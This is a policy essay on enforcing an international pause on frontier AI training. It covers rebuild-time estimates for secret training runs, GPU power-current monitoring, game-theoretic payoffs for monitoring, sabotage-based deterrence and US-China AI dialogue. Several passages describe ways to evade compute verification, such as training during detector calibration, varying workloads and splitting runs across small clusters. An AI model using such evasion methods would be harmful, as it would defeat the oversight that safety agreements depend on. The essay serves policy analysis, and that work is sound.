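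| Proposal | What states give up | How long | What resuming requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pause (AI Futures Project) | Permission to improve frontier models | Until other rules are ready | A government order |
| Plan A | Frontier development, and secrecy about chips and research | 2035 to 2040 | Restarting with chips already in place |
| MIRI's draft | Training above a limit, unmonitored clusters and some research | Until development is safe | Lifting the limit, with chips already in place |
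| Hardwired pause | New training chips, and later the old ones | About ten years | Making new chips and refitting data centres |

### How long a secret training run would take

A pause is safe from cheating if the other side can detect a breach and respond before the cheater has rebuilt what it gave up. The forum post *AI breakout time* proposes basing an enforceable pause on the time this rebuilding takes. For AI, that is the months needed to get enough chips plus the months needed to train on them.

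Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, or roughly 500,000 chip-months. Suppose a model worth cheating for would need ten times as much, or 5 million chip-months. The cheater would also have to hide its chips. *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, though active concealment may raise that number. With 10,000 hidden chips, and ignoring differences between types of chip, the run would take 500 months.

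Better algorithms shorten this time by reducing the computing power needed. The table uses two rates for this reduction, a halving every eight months, which Carlsmith cites, and a halving every 24 months, in case progress slows during a pause.

| Years into the pause | Length of the secret run if needs halve every 8 months | If needs halve every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 months | 500 months |
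| 2 | 63 months | 250 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 125 months |
| 6 | 1 month | 63 months |
| 10 | Half a day | 16 months |

If the other side needs two months to notice the run and six to respond, the pause is safe as long as the run takes more than eight months. That remains true for almost four years at the faster rate of improvement and almost 12 at the slower rate. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have so far. This is a reason to restrict research as well as chips, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities may have to do so, depending on how capable AI has become. But inspectors would find ideas much harder to monitor than chips.

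A better count of existing chips would also keep the pause safe for longer. At the faster rate, if the cheater could hide only 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the pause would be safe for about six years instead of four.

A high limit on lawful training shortens the time a cheater needs to finish a dangerous model after breaking the agreement. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 million chip-months to train, and states may train models with up to half that much computation. A cheater can do the first half openly, then break the agreement by continuing. On 100,000 lawful chips, the second half would take 25 months. If the limit were nine-tenths, the rest would take only five months, which is less than the six needed for a response.

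### Detecting hidden training

A general verification system might have to cover many claims. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) mentions claims about the properties of training runs, safety tests and the uses of finished models. For a pause, inspectors mainly need to know whether anyone is training a model above the limit.

States may be able to tell quickly whether registered chips are being used for prohibited training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current going into GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. A detector that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes,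 with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency were typical, monitoring 100,000 chips separately would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the method by training a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work. The detector can then learn to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong.

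Metering the power use of a whole data centre may be more practical. Chips that train a model together work in regular steps, which give their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a test based on this rhythm catches most disguised training runs within a day, although varying the amount of work in each step makes the test less effective. A state with years to prepare might find other ways to disguise training.

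*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a higher standard for checks on chips that are supposed to do only inference. Its author would be confident in a check that accounted for more than 95 per cent of a chip's computation, wiped its memory every few minutes, or recomputed the model's answers so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave the data centre inside them. The author knew of no prototype that did any of these.

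Unregistered chips are a harder problem because inspectors have to find them before they can attach a meter. Fithian thinks most have left a trail of sales and tax records, since a business that hides $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. That reasoning applies to companies, but a government that wants to hide chips doesn't need the deduction and controls the tax office.

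A cheater might also spread its training over groups of chips too small to need registration. MIRI has worked on a definition that exempts groups with no more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Matching 100,000 such chips would then take 6,250 separate groups. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes limiting each group's memory as well. This would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier training run and require five times as many groups, giving intelligence agencies more to find.

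### When the time to respond runs out

In Gan's model, the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause, even while both countries keep to it. Neither side improves its models, but each keeps adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within ten months would be adequate at first, but after a year the follower could catch up before that deadline.

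Gan then asks when both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other side catches the cheater in time, it resumes development and both get 1. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance q of catching it in time satisfies

3.2(1 − q) + q ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 32 per cent. As the time for catching a cheater gets shorter, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep q at that level, and this costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating and won't spend more than that on monitoring.

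| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff falls below 1, the payoff from racing. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would be even harder to deter, because it could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

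Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the simulation a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the last stage of development first. A 32 per cent chance of detection would deter only a government that weighs its gains as the example assumes, and about two in three secret projects would still go undetected.

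Growing computing power does nevertheless shorten the time a cheater needs. Under a hardwired pause, in which states stop making training chips and retire the old ones, a cheater's computing power would fall instead. Better algorithms would still shorten the time, as in the earlier table.

Gan also found a weakness that more inspectors can't fix. The main example assumes that racing has a 40 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, but the scenario used for the model's other numbers puts the chance at 80 per cent. At that level of risk, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to resume is therefore not credible, and monitoring does not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made racing less dangerous. Pauses that rely on the threat of a renewed race are therefore least secure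 when that race would be most dangerous.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could respond to a breach by disabling the other side's project instead of racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the work, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Every state keeps the option to build a dangerous model, but taking that option becomes risky. The effect resembles tying hands, except that a rival imposes the penalty.

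Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 to the builder, and that successful sabotage would destroy equipment worth 30. Building is worthwhile if the chance of successful sabotage is below 77 per cent. The rival loses 100 if the project is decisive, and would lose 20 to retaliation if it attacked. It will therefore attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of being decisive. If an attack also carries a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the rival would lose 1,000, it will attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 70 per cent chance of being decisive.

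The first difficulty is observing the project well enough. Satellite photographs can reveal a large data centre but can't show which program it is running, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. The builder can also put its machines underground or spread them out. Even a successful strike may miss copies of a partly trained model stored elsewhere. The required 77 per cent chance of success would be hard to achieve under these conditions.

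States would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. AI advances in many small steps, most of which look like ordinary commercial work, and no obvious point separates a better product from a bid for dominance. A state developing AI could use the salami tactics that strategists feared in Europe, keeping each step too small to justify an attack. A rival that set a low threshold for sabotage to prevent this would often attack harmless projects.

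The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A nuclear-armed state might respond to a strike on its data centres with a strike of its own, and it would have trouble telling limited sabotage from the start of a war. Fear of sabotage could also encourage a builder to rush to finish before its rival was ready.

A treaty could reduce some of these problems by defining a breach in advance and giving inspectors access. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher considers penalties for violators that range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. Carlsmith suggests putting approved data centres where other states could attack them, which would make the harshest penalties easier to carry out. If a response took days instead of six months, a pause could remain safe with a much shorter rebuild time. But members would have to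 accept the danger of war as part of the agreement.

### The case against a ten-year closure

A long closure is expensive if it proves unnecessary, even though existing models would remain available. Investors reacted badly to the much weaker proposal in Amodei's September essay. The Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Intel's shares fell 6 per cent and Nvidia's 3 per cent after the essay, although one analyst expected no material slowdown because companies could keep selling access to current models.

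By the earlier calculation, a party should accept a pause without an exit only if it puts the chance of a mistake below one in three. A government might be that sure about the next two years and much less sure about the tenth. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest continuing to learn during a pause by allowing declared research on training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Such research could show whether it was safe to resume, and having the chips in place would make resuming faster. But the chips would also give the host country a head start if it seized them.

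A pause can also outlast the danger that justified it. *The possibility of an indefinite pause* argues that a long pause makes the eventual jump in capability larger, because the means of training better models accumulate unused. Society could foresee the jump and keep extending the pause. A hardwired pause would weaken this effect because training chips would not accumulate, but unused ideas still would. After ten years, many owners of approved models and inference-only factories would also have a commercial interest in keeping the pause.

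The proposal for a hardwired pause acknowledges that the pause could turn today's leading developers into privileged monopolists unless regulators limit their market power. *AI pause will likely backfire* raises a graver political objection, that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. A body that tracked all advanced chips and decided which models could run on them would certainly have unusual power over what people could compute. The danger depends on who appoints the body and whether member states can overrule it, and a treaty can settle both. But making the body easier to overrule also makes it easier to reopen the option to race.

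Countries outside the agreement could also undermine it, because better algorithms would let them catch up with fewer chips. Members could use the chip supply chain to slow such a country to some extent. Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching one by agreement, even though he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that treaties restrain determined states at all. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The article argues that American promises of protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building weapons. Four additional nuclear states in more than half a century could also count as a success, since many more had the ability. The point about protection is stronger,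 because states gave up the nuclear option more readily when they had another source of security. No pause proposal has yet offered China or the United States a comparable substitute for being ahead in AI.

### Why an easily lifted pause invites racing

If governments respond to these objections by staying ready to resume quickly, neither side has much reason to trust the pause. A country that stops training but keeps buying chips is making itself readier to race, even if it doesn't intend to. If its stock doubles every six months, it will have 16 times as many chips after two years. The other country can see this and will build up its own stock, and an early restart by either will then be a greater threat to the other.

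A fixed end date makes this worse because it gives the pause a known final round. Under Plan A, both countries would know years ahead that training resumes in 2040, and both would want their chips, engineers and plans ready by then.

This argument supports removing chips more than it supports a ten-year pause. Two countries could agree to retire their training chips and still review the pause every two years. If they decided to resume, both would have to rebuild over the same period, in view of each other. People in 2028 could still change course, but neither country could gain a decisive lead by doing so suddenly. If the first review ended the agreement, both countries would have scrapped valuable equipment for a short pause. They might instead put the chips in monitored storage for the first few years, as Iran did with its surplus centrifuges, and accept the shorter rebuild time.

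### What the United States and China have agreed

Negotiations between the two governments are at a much earlier stage. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

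The two leaders met again in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) noted that the White House had given no start date for the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

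On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by setting up an AI dialogue with China (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents.

Under these arrangements, neither country gives up any option to train AI. They could help one country learn of an accident in the other sooner, if the other chooses to report it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

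Amodei has described a series of more ambitious agreements. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. A joint requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress. A speed limit may therefore be easier to accept than a halt, but it would be harder to verify. During a halt, inspectors can look for any large training run, but under a speed limit they would have to measure how much each permitted run improved the model.

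More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI, but not to slow AI now. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Counting chips and testing meters would take time under any of the proposals, and starting early commits neither country to a pause.

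Trump has shown little interest in going further. In September he dismissed the risks and said the United States had to stay ahead of China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries currently allow. He believes China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which makes any limit on the race harder to negotiate.
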